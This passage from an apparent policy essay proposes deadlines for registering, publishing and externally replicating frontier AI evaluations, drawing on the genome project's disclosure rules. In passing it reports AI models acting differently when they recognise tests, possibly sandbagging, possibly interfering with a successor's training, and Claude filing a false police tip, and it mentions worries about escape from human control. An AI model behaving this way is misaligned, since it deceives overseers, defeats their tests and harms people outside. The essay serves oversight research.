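| OpenAI's preview report on GPT-5.6 | Preview launch, 26 June | 26 June | None |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress | End of its work there, 29 October | 5 November | 7 days |
| METR's review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Version dated 11 February | 12 March | 29 days |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | Position at 15 July | 14 August | 30 days |
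| METR's review of the August report | Position at 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |
| Claude's false tip to the police | July | 9 October | 70–100 days |
| The missing biological filters | End of the gap, April | 14 August | 106–135 days |

METR (2026) gives the date of the Opus 4.6 review. Companies and evaluators can evidently publish within a month when they plan to. Reports on incidents took much longer, partly because a company first has to notice the incident. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does not speed up discovery. If the deadline started when the incident occurred, a company with poor monitoring would repeatedly and visibly miss it.

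### A draft rule

The HGP's leaders had a public index of planned sequencing, a short deadline and an exercise in which centres checked one another's data. AI developers could adapt all three. The day counts below are illustrative.

1. Two weeks before it first uses a model internally, a developer registers the evaluations it plans to run.
2. Within 7 days of first internal use, it sends hazardous details to named bodies, such as AISI.
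3. Within 30 days, it publishes a summary result for every registered evaluation, with enough of the method to interpret it, or explains why a result is missing.
4. Within 90 days, two outside teams publish the results of repeating a sample of the tests.
5. Test items stay private until the testers have replaced them.
6. The developer reports serious incidents within 30 days of the event.

This is a duty to release, like the Bermuda Principles. A safety test for whether a company may publish a model's weights could use the same results.

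"First internal use" needs a definition that a company cannot easily stretch. It could mean the first day that staff outside the teams that train and test the model can use it for real work. The company's access logs would record that date, and an embedded evaluator could check it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason to start this early. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before launch. For example, a model might interfere with its successor's training. Apollo says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Even first internal use may therefore be too late for some tests.

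The outside teams would need to allow for chance. If a model's true score is about 60%, its score on a random sample of 100 questions will typically differ from that by about five percentage points. Chance could easily explain a gap of three points between the developer's figure and the repeat, but a gap of 15 would need another explanation. The teams should also write some new questions of similar difficulty. A model that scores 80% on the developer's questions and 60% on the new ones was probably trained on some of the originals or on similar ones. Hugging Face's policy chief argued in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

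The named bodies would become targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and later tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models. The list of recipients should probably be short, and each recipient should get only the details it needs.

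### The dates for an imagined model

Suppose a company first uses a model internally on 1 March 2027 and launches it 90 days later, on 30 May. The table shows when each step would be due if the deadlines ran from first internal use and if they ran from launch.

| Step | Deadline | Counted from internal use | Counted from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the evaluations | 14 days before | 15 February | 16 May |
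| Hazardous details reach named bodies | 7 days | 8 March | 6 June |
| Summary results become public | 30 days | 31 March | 29 June |
| Outside teams report | 90 days | 30 May | 28 August |

If the deadlines run from first internal use, the public sees the summary two months before launch, and the outside teams report on launch day. If they run from launch, customers use the model for a month before they see any results, and the company's own staff have by then used it for four months. In general, if a company uses a model internally for g days before launch and has d days to publish, the public waits d days from first internal use under the first rule and g + d days under the second.

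As with weights, a rule that applies at launch would miss any model that a company never launches, such as the internal one that Anthropic disclosed in August. It would also give a company a reason to delay launching its best model, and the period before launch may be when outsiders most need to know about it.

Companies would resist the earlier dates. Competitors would learn from a summary published on 31 March that a new model exists and roughly how good it is. OpenAI's terms with Transluce currently forbid publishing any results on internal-only models. A compromise would be to send the summary to the named bodies on 31 March and publish it at launch or after 90 days of internal use, whichever comes first. Officials would then know early, competitors would get less warning, and companies could not keep a model secret indefinitely.

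### Selective testing

A company that chooses which results to publish can make almost any model look good. Moonshot chose its own benchmarks for Kimi K3, and other developers do the same. Reporting only the best of several runs also makes a model look better. If a score typically varies by two points between runs, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the average. Registration prevents this if the company has to report every planned run.

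Registration doesn't stop a company from trying a test in secret and registering it only if the model does well, or from registering easy tests. The developers would need to agree on a minimum set of tests that everyone runs, and let the outside teams add others. A duty to publish also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, a drawback that METR has acknowledged, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. A minimum set would help with this too, because a company could not avoid a bad result by skipping one of the required tests.

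Cotra has a more basic worry, that talk of auditing safety claims is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, two outside teams could repeat a test that measures the wrong thing. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but it also strengthens the case for publishing results and methods. Researchers are more likely to develop better tests if they can see how the present ones fail.

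### Models that recognise tests

METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they then behave better (METR). If a model recognises a test, outside teams may repeat the test exactly and still learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Genome centres did not have this problem, because DNA does not change when a second centre checks its sequence.

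This affects tests of a model's behaviour most. A hacking test can still show a model's minimum capability, because a model could deliberately do badly but cannot solve a hard task just by behaving well. A summary should therefore report how often the model appeared to recognise the test. It should also include incidents from real use, because an event like the false police tip shows what a model did when its actions reached the outside world. METR is also considering more realistic simulations but isn't sure they are feasible.

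### Uneven burdens and antitrust law

The Bermuda Principles covered only large sequencing centres, and an evaluation rule could likewise exempt small developers unless their models are near the frontier. Outside checks would still need many people. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If ten companies each released four models a year, and two teams each did that much work on every model, the checks would take about 2,200 person-weeks a year, or nearly 50 full-time people. Repeating only a sample of the tests should take much less work.

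The number of independent teams may be a tighter limit than the number of people. Reuters reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If ten companies each needed two teams, this rule would require 20 separate teams, and OpenAI has announced only four. The companies could begin with one outside team each, or let an evaluator work for several companies if it used different staff for each.

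Developers that agree on common publication dates must also comply with antitrust law, which restricts how competitors coordinate. The draft rule should lower the antitrust risk because it leaves companies free to choose their prices and launch dates. The register is riskier because, in the example, competitors would learn of a planned model 15 weeks before launch. A neutral body could keep each entry sealed until the summary is due.

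Publishing results to everyone probably carries less antitrust risk than exchanging them privately. The drug companies in the SNP Consortium had a similar reason for making their database free. The Frontier Model Forum's second tier is in tension with this approach, because it lets developers share detailed methods with one another but not with the public. Sending those methods to government bodies instead of competitors would reduce the antitrust risk and still keep the details from people who might misuse them.
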